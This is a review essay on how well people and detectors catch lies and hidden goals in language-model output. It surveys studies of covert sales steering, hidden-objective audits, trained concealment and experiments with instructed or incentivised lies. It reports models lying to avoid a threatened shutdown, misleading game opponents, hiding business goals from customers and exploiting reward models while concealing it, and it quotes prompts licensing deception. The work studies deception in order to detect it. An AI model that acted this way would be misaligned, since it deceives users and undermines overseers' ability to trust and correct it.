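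Jones and colleagues found that false arguments looked different from true ones. They had a language model label the tactics in each of their 3,563 conversations. Models arguing for a false answer used mathematics less often and more often acknowledged the other person's view before contradicting it. Models also flattered people, and those they flattered were more likely to end up agreeing with them. But flattery was not clearly linked to falsehood, so it is a better sign that the person will agree than that the model is lying.

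The clearest sign of a false answer was that the models sometimes stopped defending it. They abandoned a false answer in 8.0% of conversations, but abandoned a true one only once in 1,467. On one question, about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day, the model arguing for the false answer backed down 54% of the time. A user who kept pressing for a worked explanation might therefore catch some lies. But GPT-5 never backed down in 702 conversations. The researchers had removed the questions that caused the most trouble, but that doesn't fully explain the difference, because on the remaining questions the models in the earlier experiments had still given up in 4.6% of conversations where they argued for a false answer.

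Verified quotations, an opponent and feedback on a bad record changed accuracy by ten points or more in at least some comparisons. Nobody has tested whether people can use stylistic signs like those the RogueAI formula picked up, so there is no comparable figure for attention to style.

### A right answer is not a verdict of lying

These experiments measure whether people reach the right answer, not whether they think the adviser lied. A student who remembers some physics can reject a false answer and think that the adviser made an honest mistake. Someone else may find the adviser evasive and still accept its answer.

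Consultancy comes closest to a judgment of honesty, because a judge who rejects the adviser's answer has in effect decided that the adviser is arguing for a wrong answer. But the judge may not have caught a false statement. An adviser can argue for a wrong answer using only genuine quotations and leaving out the decisive one, which is misleading but not a lie.

It is unclear whether Wen and colleagues' models lied. Nobody checked whether the models could answer correctly when asked plainly, so their false statements may have been errors under the working definition. Evans and colleagues would have more reason to call the statements lies, because training had selected them for winning approval, with little pressure to be true.

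After the fifth conversation in their first experiment, Jones and colleagues asked participants to rate how likely it was that the adviser had made mistakes and how likely it was that someone had told it to mislead them. For the adviser that had been wrong every time, the average ratings were 5.7 for mistakes and 5.9 for deliberate deception, out of 7. Participants had noticed that something was wrong, but considered an honest error about as likely as deliberate deception. The researchers conclude that people are poor at telling ignorance from malice.

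That conclusion goes slightly too far. Every adviser that argued for a false answer had been instructed to, so the ratings can't show whether people could tell a lying adviser from an honestly mistaken one. The closest thing to an honest mistake came from advisers arguing for true answers. When GPT-5 discussed how smooth a billiard-ball-sized Earth would be, it repeatedly gave Mount Everest nearly four times its correct height. A fair test would include honestly mistaken advisers, perhaps ones that had read a faulty source. After each conversation, participants would say whether the adviser's answer was right and, if not, whether the adviser knew it was wrong.

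## Whether people notice a concealed goal or a false claim about values

People can check a false answer about physics against the right one, and a broken promise in Diplomacy shows up in the next move, but a concealed goal may never come to light. Suppose a shop has told its assistant to promote a particular laptop, and the assistant tells a customer that this laptop suits her best. She can look up the price and battery life, which may be exactly as described, but not why the assistant picked that laptop.

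A model's aims are also less certain than facts about a laptop. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues write that worries about misaligned AI assume that models have consistent preferences and that these preferences influence what they do. They say nobody has yet rigorously tested either assumption.

Experimenters mostly avoid this problem by writing a goal into the assistant's instructions and then asking people whether they noticed it. Noticing a goal is not quite the same as catching a lie, because an assistant can steer someone with true statements or with praise that nobody could prove false.

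### Telling a sales goal from a model's own preference

Models prefer some options to others even without a sales goal, so a recommendation alone is little evidence of a concealed one. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore first asked each of 15 models 20 times which of two options it would recommend, for 540 everyday decisions. If a model clearly preferred one option, the researchers gave it a system prompt (instructions that a business writes and its customers never see) telling it to get the customer to take the other. In one decision, an airline customer who is very short of money asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. Without a goal, the assistant recommended the refund all 20 times. When told to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and gave the customer's tight finances as the reason.

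Some system prompts stated only the goal. Jiang and colleagues call the replies to these prompts overt, although the customer couldn't see the goal. Covert prompts also told the assistant to hide its goal and write like a neutral adviser, which made the models more restrained. The nine open-source models pushed the business's option in 54% of overt replies, 26% of covert replies and 14% of replies when they had no goal.

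Two human annotators labelled 300 replies for the study. For 100 replies that pushed an option, they also judged whether the push came from a business's goal or from the model itself. Guessing would have been right about 50% of the time.

| Share judged correctly | Overt test (50 replies) | Covert test (50 replies) |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 64% | 56% |
| The other annotator | 80% | 66% |
| Trained program, reading the reply only | 88% | 58% |

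The annotators averaged 72% on the overt test and 61% on the covert one. With so few replies, that drop could be due to chance, but the program's drop is too large to be explained that way.

These are the study's only figures for how well people recognised a hidden goal. The accuracies of 79% and 83% that Jiang and colleagues emphasise are for programs they trained on thousands of labelled replies. Those programs also had a different task. They decided whether a push exploited something the customer had disclosed, such as distress or money worries. The study's AUROC scores, which measure how well a program ranks one kind of reply above another (50% is chance), are also for programs. No customers took part. The annotators were looking for a goal and had no decision of their own to make, so a customer in an ordinary chat would probably do worse.

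The programs' results give some support to the view that machine deception leaves traces. A program trained only on overt replies was near chance at detecting the goal behind covert replies from models not included in its training data, with an AUROC of 53%. Training on a mixture of styles raised this to 84%. Covert replies therefore contain a pattern, but people who have seen only open sales pitches may not recognise it.

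Exploitation was easier to recognise than the goal behind it, and programs spotted it about as well in covert replies as in overt ones. A customer might also recognise it by noticing when an agent uses her money worries as a reason for her to spend more. But the programs missed exploitation more often when the customer really was anxious or short of money. Jiang and colleagues suggest this is because comforting and exploitative sentences share most of their words.

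### What shoppers noticed

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular eBook readers in the United States to choose a book, which they expected to receive, from a catalogue of about 5,500. The software randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some readers used an ordinary search page, and others chatted with an assistant running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Afterwards, the researchers asked the readers whether they had perceived any bias or promotional steering and, if so, which books it had favoured.

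The detection score in the table is the share of sponsored books among those a reader named. Readers who reported no bias scored zero.

| | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Assistant, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Assistant with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
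| Assistant with instructions to persuade and conceal it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The score combines noticing bias with identifying the favoured books, and readers were much worse at noticing bias. When the assistant was told to persuade, 22.3% of readers reported bias, and 14.6% did when it was also told to conceal this. Readers who reported bias usually identified the favoured books correctly. Of the books they named, 80.1% were sponsored in the first group and 68.0% in the second. This fits Levine's account, in which people fail mainly because nothing makes them suspicious. But the other readers might not have done as well once alerted, because those who noticed may have had the assistants whose bias was most obvious.

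Every group saw some promotion, so the experiment didn't measure how often people see bias in an impartial assistant. The nearest comparison is the group whose assistant listed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. The published figures imply that about 10% of those readers reported bias. With that group as the baseline, d-prime is about 0.5 for readers whose assistant tried to persuade them and about 0.25 for readers whose assistant also hid its attempt to persuade. The second value is almost the same as Bond and DePaulo's average for human lies. Both values are rough estimates because the baseline group's assistant also favoured some books.

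The result for labelled books is odd because the labels showed readers which books were sponsored. Salvi and colleagues suggest that readers saw the labels but did not connect them to the chatbot's arguments. The wording of the question may also have mattered, because a reader who sees "Sponsored" next to a book may think of advertising rather than bias.

The conversations did contain cues. Assistants instructed to persuade wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, and still wrote 29 more when concealing their aim. They added caveats to unsponsored books far more often. The more caveats an assistant added to those books, or the more flatly it described them, the more likely the reader was to choose a sponsored one. Shoppers might therefore learn more from how an assistant describes unsponsored books than from its praise for sponsored ones.

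Few of these assistants told a lie that a judge could confirm. Claims that the catalogue showed to be false were only 3 percentage points more common for sponsored books. Plausible claims about a book's reception that couldn't be verified from the catalogue were 43 points more common. Readers couldn't check these claims because the researchers had asked them not to search the web.

### How strongly the experiment hints at the answer

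In an earlier experiment, many more people noticed. Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, had 528 people in Britain question a GPT-4 assistant about two novels by Haruki Murakami for up to ten minutes. The assistant had instructions to favour one novel without lying. Sixty-one percent of participants said it was trying to influence them, and nearly all of these named the right novel. About 36% of participants would have chosen differently if the assistant had favoured the other novel. The steering also worked on people who had noticed it.

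But the participants had good reason to suspect the assistant, because the researchers had told them that it served a seller who preferred to sell some books over others, and had offered a bonus for correct answers about the steering. Every assistant in the experiment steered, so the study counted anyone who answered "yes" out of general cynicism as having detected the steering.

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave no such hints. Their 233 participants discussed imaginary financial or emotional dilemmas with an assistant that was neutral, had a hidden aim of steering them towards a harmful option, or had that aim plus a list of psychological tactics. The researchers never asked about ulterior motives, but some participants mentioned them in their feedback.

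| | What participants knew beforehand | Question about steering | Share who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabour, emotional dilemmas | No hint | None | 8–10% |
| Sabour, financial dilemmas | No hint | None | 13–29% |
| Salvi, persuasion concealed | No hint | Yes | 15% |
| Salvi, persuasion not concealed | No hint | Yes | 22% |
| Werner | Assistant served a seller | Yes, with a bonus | 61% |

These experiments used different models and tasks, so the table can't isolate the effect of the hints. Still, the highest figure comes from the experiment that did most to make people suspicious. Sabour and colleagues' figures may understate suspicion, since some people may have had doubts they didn't mention.

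Of the three experiments, only Sabour and colleagues' included an impartial assistant for comparison. None of the people who discussed financial dilemmas with it mentioned ulterior motives, and 2.5% of those who discussed emotional dilemmas did. So people rarely voiced suspicion unprompted, and when they did, it was seldom misplaced. The groups had about 40 people each, so the 13% in the table is about five people.

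In the financial dilemmas, about 60% of participants' decisions shifted to a harmful option after they talked to a manipulative assistant. The paper gives both 28% and 36% for a neutral assistant. Yet 79–87% of people with a manipulative assistant found it helpful, compared with 97.5% of those with the neutral one. Giving an assistant a list of tactics didn't increase its influence on decisions, but it may have made the manipulation easier to notice, since the 29% comes from the group whose assistant had the list.

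#### Steering opinions

People may find it even harder to notice that software is steering their opinions. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* describes experiments in which more than 2,500 people wrote about issues such as fracking and the death penalty with a biased autocomplete tool. Their opinions shifted in the direction of the tool's bias, apparently without their knowing, and neither a warning beforehand nor an explanation afterwards prevented this. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, appears to describe the same research, which was published in Science Advances.

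Nahar and colleagues' warning about fabricated answers helped a little, but someone still forming a view on fracking has less knowledge to check a suggestion against. The autocomplete tool also makes no claims of its own, so it can influence people without lying to them.

### When concealed goals are rare

Hidden goals may be uncommon, and Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) argue in *Unknown Unknowns* that detection fails when they are rare, even under favourable conditions. They describe ten "hidden intentions", including covert product promotion, political slant, false authority and needless refusals. They then used two small models to generate replies to 4,000 prompts. Half the replies plainly showed one of these behaviours, and the researchers asked ten language models, but no people, to identify those replies.

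When GPT-4.1 was given a description of the behaviour to look for, it caught 88% of the cases and wrongly flagged 10% of the clean replies. When it was told to look for manipulation in general, it caught 80% and wrongly flagged 19%. Customers are in the second situation, because they don't know what an assistant might be hiding. If one reply in a hundred contained a hidden intention, only about 4% of GPT-4.1's flags would be correct under the general instructions.

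More capable models still made many errors. In the general test, OpenAI's o3 wrongly flagged only 3% of clean replies but missed 52% of the cases, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 missed 2% of the cases but flagged 66% of clean replies. GPT-5.4 made fewer false accusations than GPT-4.1 but missed more cases.

People would probably do no better. If one shopping assistant in a hundred concealed a goal, and readers reported bias as often as the readers in Salvi and colleagues' study did, fewer than 2% of their reports would be correct.

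This argument is strongest for judgments of single replies. A goal in a system prompt can affect every conversation with that assistant, so an auditor who compared hundreds of them might notice that it keeps favoring the same brand. Goals that surface only with certain people would be harder to find this way. Srivastav and colleagues cite research in which a model behaved well with most users but subtly steered those who seemed vulnerable.

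An honest reply is also hard to define, and Srivastav and colleagues acknowledge that in real use there is no agreed standard for a reply free of manipulation. One of their examples of hidden intentions in public models comes from a small DeepSeek model. Asked whether to recommend Chevrolet or Dongfeng cars, it wrote "Cheapskate Chevrolet". The researchers class this as commercial manipulation, but it could just as easily be a slip by a weak model.

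### What investigators can do with more access

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and to avoid revealing that it did so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three teams found it. They could search the model's training data for clues and use its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to study its internal activity. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and did not find the objective.

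With only one failed team, we can't tell how much of the difference came from access and how much from skill or luck. But ordinary users are in a worse position than that team, because they have less time and no particular reason to think there is anything to find.

People can also refuse what a deceptive agent wants without noticing the deception. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, agents used false identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project, who rejected their code. The rejection doesn't show that the maintainer doubted the identities, because a maintainer can read code and reject it regardless of who sent it. A customer can't inspect the reasons behind a recommendation in the same way.

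### Claims about values

None of these experiments asked people to tell a model's sincere statements about its values from insincere ones, so there is no accuracy figure for assurances such as "I have no agenda" or "I put your interests first". People's reports that an assistant favoured certain books are a poor substitute, because people can notice favouritism in a list of recommendations even if the assistant never describes its motives.

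The wording of such statements may not help judges tell true ones from false ones. A model trained to promote one company and a model with no such bias can both output the same denial of having favourites. Even a perfect reader would then do no better than chance, and only the models' behaviour could separate them. A test could take its insincere statements from Cooney and colleagues' models, which were trained to deny a hidden trait. Some judges could read only the denial, and others could also give the model tasks that might expose the trait.

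Sincere statements for comparison may be harder to find. If an ordinary model has no stable preferences, a possibility that Slama and colleagues' question leaves open, its assurance that it cares about the customer is neither sincere nor a lie. It would be closer to what Frankfurt describes as a statement made without regard to truth. An experimenter who labelled it "true" would be scoring judges against an answer that nobody has established.

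## Whether an instructed lie is a fair test

Researchers asked for or allowed most of the machine lies that people have judged. Nahar and colleagues told ChatGPT to fabricate answers, and Jones and colleagues assigned their adviser the answer it had to defend. An agent that lies to a customer has usually not been told to, and its lies may be easier or harder to spot.

### Why researchers ask for lies

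When researchers instruct a model to lie, they know which of its answers are meant to be lies. Cooney and colleagues took trivia questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. The model then answered each question twice, once after an instruction that encouraged honesty and once after an instruction that encouraged lying. The researchers wrote 64 instructions of each kind, and the lying ones ranged from direct orders to pressure and role-play. This gave them about 5,000 answers, in which each intended lie can be compared with a truthful answer to the same question, and anyone with the prompts and the model can generate more.

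Uninstructed lies are rarer and harder to compare with truths. Wright and colleagues point out that people who choose when to lie in an experiment do so less often, and perhaps only on topics they feel confident about. A difference between their lies and their truths may then come from the topics.

The problem is worse with models, because some lie readily under pressure and others hardly at all. If a test uses unrequested lies, most of the lies could come from one model and most of the truths from another. A judge who could only tell the two models apart would then seem good at detecting lies.

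### The same dispute about human lies

Psychologists have faced this question with human liars. The neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher has argued that people who lie on cue are only following instructions. Deception is usually voluntary, as *Memory-Based Deception Detection* notes, and comes without warning.

Other critics object that the experimenter has approved the lie. A permitted lie breaks no rule and carries no risk of punishment, so the liar may feel little guilt or strain and give fewer signs of either. If so, laboratory experiments make lies look harder to detect than they are.

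Direct comparisons give this objection little support. Wright and colleagues cite an experiment by Feeley in which judges were equally accurate on permitted and unpermitted lies. In another, by Feeley and de Turck, the permitted lies came with more behavioural cues, the opposite of what the critics expected. Sporer and Schwandt pooled 11 studies and found that permission affected only one cue, smiling, which increased when the lies were unpermitted but isn't visible to someone reading text.

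*Lie Detection from Multiple Cues* (Hartwig and Bond, 2014) compares laboratory lies with real ones in a larger analysis, covering 144 groups of speakers and 26,866 messages. It measures how well a formula combining several cues could tell lies from truths. In 16 of the groups, the speakers badly wanted to be believed. Their lies were all spontaneous, mostly covered up a crime, and were typically told during a criminal investigation. The correlation between the formula's predictions and actual lying was 0.55 in these groups, 0.48 for moderately motivated speakers, and 0.54 for speakers with no motive beyond the experimenter's instruction. These differences were not statistically significant.

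Hartwig and Bond suggest that pressure affects honest speakers too. An innocent suspect in a police interview wants to be believed as much as a guilty one, so both seem tense. Bond and DePaulo similarly found that speakers who were motivated to be believed looked more deceptive to judges.

This is fairly good evidence that human lies told on instruction aren't unusually hard to detect, but it comes from only sixteen groups, and researchers can rarely be as sure who lied in a criminal case as in a laboratory. The correlations also measure how much information the cues contain, and a judge might not use all of it. Researchers fitted a formula to each group separately, so the useful cues could differ between a police station and a psychology department even if their total value is the same.

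#### Levine's cheating experiments

*Sitting in Judgment* describes Levine's procedure for getting people to lie without asking them to. A student plays a trivia game for a cash prize with a partner who secretly works for the researchers. The experimenter goes out, leaving the answers in the room, and the partner encourages the student to cheat. An interviewer then asks the student whether they cheated.

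Some students cheat and deny it. Nobody has told them to, and they believe that university rules apply and that they could be expelled. The researchers know the truth because their partner was in the room. But because the students chose whether to cheat, those who did may differ from the honest ones in other ways, such as boldness, and a judge could be picking up on those differences.

Some experiments are a compromise between studying lies people choose to tell and ordering them to lie. *Cues to Lying May be Deceptive* reports a game in which speakers chose when to lie. The researchers concluded that a liar's behaviour depends partly on what the liar thinks the listener expects. Wright and colleagues kept the order but gave the listener a stake in the outcome. A card told each speaker whether to lie or tell the truth about an opinion, and £50 prizes went to the most credible speaker and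 the most accurate listener. The speaker had the experimenter's permission to lie, but the listener had given no such permission and stood to lose by believing a lie.

#### Why the human result may not apply to models

A person who reads "lie" on a card still lies in her own words and manner. A language model writes its reply as a continuation of everything in its prompt, so the wording of the instruction can shape the wording of the lie. Permission to lie may therefore matter much more for models than for people. Researchers can get a model to lie in four ways, which differ in how much of the lie the prompt supplies.

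### Four ways to get a lie from a model

#### By order

When a model is told to lie, the researcher usually establishes the truth beforehand by asking it the question plainly. The judge then sees a single statement or an argument, often mixed with truthful ones from the same model.

Instructions to lie may also include advice on how to do it. Half of Cooney and colleagues' lying instructions told the model to keep up the lie if challenged. In Kleinberg and colleagues' experiments, how well the invented stories passed as true depended on what the prompt told the model about its readers. A judge's accuracy at detecting instructed lies therefore partly reflects how good the instructions were.

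#### By licence

In RogueAI, the festival game, for example, one of the two agents had permission to lie. According to the prompts, which Candussio and colleagues have published, both agents were told that the detective would shut off the AI that seemed guilty, and that "your survival depends on convincing the detective to keep you on". Only one was also told, "You may lie, deceive, or mislead the detective if it helps you survive", and warned that getting caught was a risk. The other was ordered never to lie.

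The researchers know what each agent did on the night in question because they wrote it in the agent's instructions. They can therefore label each agent as deceptive or not, but nobody checked which replies were false. The visitor saw two conversations of up to four short replies each and had to decide which agent was deceptive.

Giving both agents the same reason to be persuasive was a good decision, because a guilty and an innocent suspect would share that reason too. But their instructions differed in more than the permission to lie. In the email case, the honest agent was told "Transparency is your strength", and the deceptive one was told to appear cooperative while subtly protecting itself. In the superhero case, the permission was closer to an order, since the villain was told to "lie, mislead, or divert the investigation when it benefits you". A visitor who identified the deceptive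 agent could have been responding to any of these differences.

#### By incentive

In *Lying to Win*, Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026) gave models a reason to lie without suggesting that they lie. In their version of Twenty Questions, the model secretly picks one object from a short list, such as apple, banana, orange and pear, and must stick to it. After a few general questions, the researchers make a copy of the conversation for each object and ask about a different object in each copy. An honest model says yes in exactly one copy, so a model that says no in all of them has denied the object it picked.

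The table shows how often three models did this.

| | No stake | Told that a "yes" loses the game | Also told that losing means shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 1.3% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0% | 0.3% | 42.0% |

The prompt never mentioned lying, and it warned that denying every object would make the game invalid. The shutdown threat still made two of the three models lie. But the threat was close to an instruction, because the model knew exactly which word would get it shut down. The sample was also less varied than 300 games per condition would suggest, because the games were ten lists of objects in every possible order, and 120 of them used the same five planets.

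A model might also have switched objects when asked. This would have broken the rule about keeping the first object, but its "no" would have been true of the new one. The researchers could check for this because the model had to name its chosen object in every reply.

No people judged these lies, and it is hard to see how they could have, because a judge would see the word "no", which is the same whether it is true or false. Someone would have to see all the copies to find the contradiction.

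Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?*, obtained lies that people could judge. Their main game is Matching Pennies, in which two players each choose A or B. One wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ. The model chose first, then wrote a free message to the other player, who chose last. The researchers counted a message as deceptive if it claimed a different choice from the one the model had made. Because the choice came first, a mismatch could not be a later change of mind, as it could be in games where agents announce a move before making it. A person who didn't know the condition read each message and recorded which choice it claimed.

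They tested eight models 144 times in each situation. The totals below add up their published counts.

| Situation | Messages that contradicted the model's choice |
|---|---|
| Lying could win the game | 217 of 1,152 (18.8%) |
| The same, with a reminder that lying is morally wrong | 108 (9.4%) |
| Both players do best by coordinating | 172 (14.9%) |
| Nobody can win anything | 64 (5.6%) |
| The other player has already chosen | 50 (4.3%) |

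The models were more likely to mislead when doing so could help them, which suggests that some of these messages are deliberate lies. But models also contradicted themselves about 5% of the time when they had nothing to gain, so some of the mismatches are probably confusion. The 14.9% figure is also odd, because the game rewards coordination, which false messages make harder.

The models also varied widely in how often they misled the other player. In the main game, GPT-3.5 Turbo never did, and Llama 3 70B did 71 times out of 144.

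#### By training

A model can also learn in training to lie without being asked to in the conversation. Cooney and colleagues wrote a description of a hidden behaviour, had a model follow it in about 2,000 conversations, lightly edited the replies, and trained the model on the edited conversations with the description removed. They can tell what is true from the model's written reasoning and, for some traits, from its behaviour on unfamiliar tasks. The judge would see an ordinary denial. For example, when asked whether it thinks the user is male or female, one model replies that it has no information about the user's gender, although its reasoning assumes the user is a woman.

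This is the closest of the four to an agent that has picked up a bad habit and hides it. But the habit began as an instruction, and Cooney and colleagues think the trained models probably still resemble models following an instruction. They also had to leave out one trained model because it didn't lie consistently.

Their automated detectors did worse on trained lies than on ordered ones, and for one detector the training itself seems to be the cause. That detector reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on models instructed, rather than trained, to deny knowing the user's gender. Nobody appears to have run the equivalent test with people by showing them the same false claim obtained in all four ways.

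### Whether these designs make detection look easier or harder

RogueAI's prompt orders the lying agent to "divert" questions, which probably makes its lies easier to catch than lies in real life, because an agent without that order might not dodge questions. But a prompt can make lies harder to catch if it tells the model what judges will look for, as Kleinberg and colleagues' prompt did.

Instructed lies are also easier to catch because the liar can't choose when to lie. A model told to lie about the colour of the sun from space does so even if most readers know the answer, whereas a liar with a goal can tell the truth whenever a lie looks risky. Taylor and Bergen's results suggest that models are at least somewhat selective about when they mislead. An experiment that orders a lie on every second question therefore includes many lies that a sensible liar would not tell.

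#### A model in a role may have nothing to hide

Cooney and colleagues warn that a model playing a role may sincerely adopt the character's beliefs, in which case its false statements would not be lies by their definition. Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even if the character would believe it, because the user hears the same falsehood either way. They first sampled five answers to each question from the model as an ordinary assistant. They had three models play 15 characters with false beliefs, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a conspiracy theorist, and asked each character about 100 questions.

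Many automated detectors failed to flag false statements that a model made in character, especially when the model gave both true and false answers under the character's prompt. This fits the idea that a model in character doesn't represent its statements as false, but it doesn't prove it, because the detectors also responded to other features, such as whether the model had obeyed its instructions.

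How easily a human judge can catch an instructed lie depends heavily on which character the model plays. A model playing a flat-earther sounds sincere when it says that the Earth is flat. If signs of lying come from hiding what one knows, there will be none, and the lie will be harder to catch than one told by an agent with something to conceal, though a judge who knows that the Earth is round can still catch it. A model playing a villain under interrogation may instead behave as villains do in stories, with smooth evasions and too much charm, which would make its lies easier to catch. This may well have happened to some extent in RogueAI, whose characters included a supervillain in disguise.

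Trained models can have the same problem. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to conceal something, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. One model, trained to believe secretly that its user was a woman, still treated the user as a man 23% of the time on new tasks. When such a model says it doesn't know the user's gender, it may not be lying.

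Counting sincere statements as lies makes judges look less accurate than they are. Suppose judges disbelieve 60% of real lies and 40% of honest statements, which is a d-prime of 0.51. If a quarter of the supposed lies are sincere, judges will disbelieve only 55% of the supposed lies, and their d-prime will appear to be 0.38.

#### The judge's situation

Warning the judge makes lies easier to catch. A common definition of deception that Wright and colleagues quote requires that it come "without forewarning", but RogueAI's visitors had about as much forewarning as a judge can have. In the shopping experiments, the people who knew that the assistant served a seller were the most likely to report steering, though a warning may also produce more false accusations.

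When half of the statements in a test are lies, people may become more suspicious and so catch a larger share of the lies than they would in everyday life. The proportion of lies also affects accuracy arithmetically.

Short replies probably make lies harder to catch. RogueAI's agents had to answer concisely in one paragraph, whereas someone who uses an assistant for months has much more evidence to judge by. The form of the exchange seems to matter little for human lies, though. Hartwig and Bond's 2014 analysis found them about equally predictable in monologues, interviews and unscripted conversations.

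Using one model could distort the result in either direction. All of RogueAI's visitors questioned GPT-4.1, so the 95% interval around their accuracy reflects variation among visitors but not among models. Marioriyad and colleagues' three models lied in 0%, 27% and 42% of games under the same threat, so one model's rate would have been a poor guide to another's. Models' skill at lying may vary as much as their readiness to lie.

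The survival line in RogueAI might have made some models lie even without the licence, since Marioriyad and colleagues found that a shutdown threat can be enough. But GPT-4o, the only OpenAI model they tested, never lied. If GPT-4.1 behaved similarly, removing the licence would have left RogueAI with two honest agents. Researchers keep using licences despite the drawbacks because a model may not lie without one.

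### How many judgments a fair comparison needs

Suppose people catch instructed lies with 54% accuracy and unrequested lies with 58%. The number of independent judgments needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference that isn't there to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the experiment an 80% chance of finding one that is. This is the usual standard for statistical power. With 0.54 and 0.58, the formula gives

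n = 7.85 × (0.2484 + 0.2436) ÷ 0.0016 ≈ 2,400

judgments in each group, or about 4,800 in total. For a judge with no bias, a four-point gap corresponds to a difference of about 0.2 in d-prime.

Few of the experiments with human judges are close to large enough to reliably detect a four-point gap in accuracy between instructed and unrequested lies. With two groups the size of RogueAI's 415 sessions, an experiment would have only about a one in five chance of detecting that gap, and it could reliably detect only a gap of about ten points. A finding of "no difference" from a study that size is therefore little evidence that the two kinds of lies are equally hard to catch.

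The judgments also have to be independent, which they aren't if one person makes several. If each person judges ten statements, and the correctness of their verdicts has a correlation of 0.05, each group needs 45% more judgments, or about 3,500 from 350 people. Statements by the same speaker are related in a similar way. Adding thousands of judges doesn't help if they all judge the same model, because the experiment still tests only one liar.

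### A stronger experiment

A better test would combine Levine's approach with a setting where people use an agent for something they care about. For example, researchers could set up an online shop for second-hand laptops. The sellers would be people in some chats and language models in others. Every seller would get a file on the laptop, the same written instructions and a commission on each sale. The shop's rules would forbid false statements, as university rules did for Levine's students, and the instructions would not suggest lying or order the seller to hide anything.

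Most laptops would have a sound battery, but some would have a faulty one, which the file would mention. Buyers would have a reason to ask about the battery. A seller who said it was fine would be telling the truth about a sound battery and lying about a faulty one, so the researchers could compare the same claim when true and when false. If two laptops in five were faulty and sellers lied about a quarter of these, one conversation in ten would contain a lie. To make sure that sellers knew about the fault, the researchers would quiz human sellers on the file beforehand and put the same question neutrally to a fresh copy of each model.

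The buyers would spend real money and hear nothing about lying. The researchers would first measure suspicion by whether a buyer pays a small fee for an independent inspection. After the sale, they would ask an open question about how the conversation went. They would then ask whether the seller had said anything false and whether the seller knew it was false, leaving these questions until last because they would make people suspicious. Finally, the researchers would explain the experiment and refund anyone who had bought a faulty laptop.

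Two more groups of chats would address the question of instructed lies directly. In one, researchers would instruct the sellers to deny the fault, then compare their lies with those other sellers told unprompted about the same laptops. In the other, researchers would warn buyers that some sellers lie. The models should come from several companies, and the analysis should treat each model as one speaker.

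The experiment needs many more people when lies are rare. Detecting a difference of 0.2 in d-prime takes about 6,900 judgments in each group when one statement in ten is a lie and about 2,500 when half are, assuming that judges are about as suspicious as Bond and DePaulo's. It takes more if few buyers voice any suspicion. Each judgment needs a new person, because nobody can be an unwarned buyer twice.

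The live shop would therefore be best for finding large effects. Detecting a difference of 0.4 in d-prime, for example, would take about 1,700 buyers in each group. For smaller differences, the researchers could show the recorded conversations to other people, who would know that some sellers had lied and could each judge several conversations. That would measure how well warned readers tell each kind of lie, instructed or unrequested, from the truth. The main difference between the two comparisons would be the prompt's influence on style.
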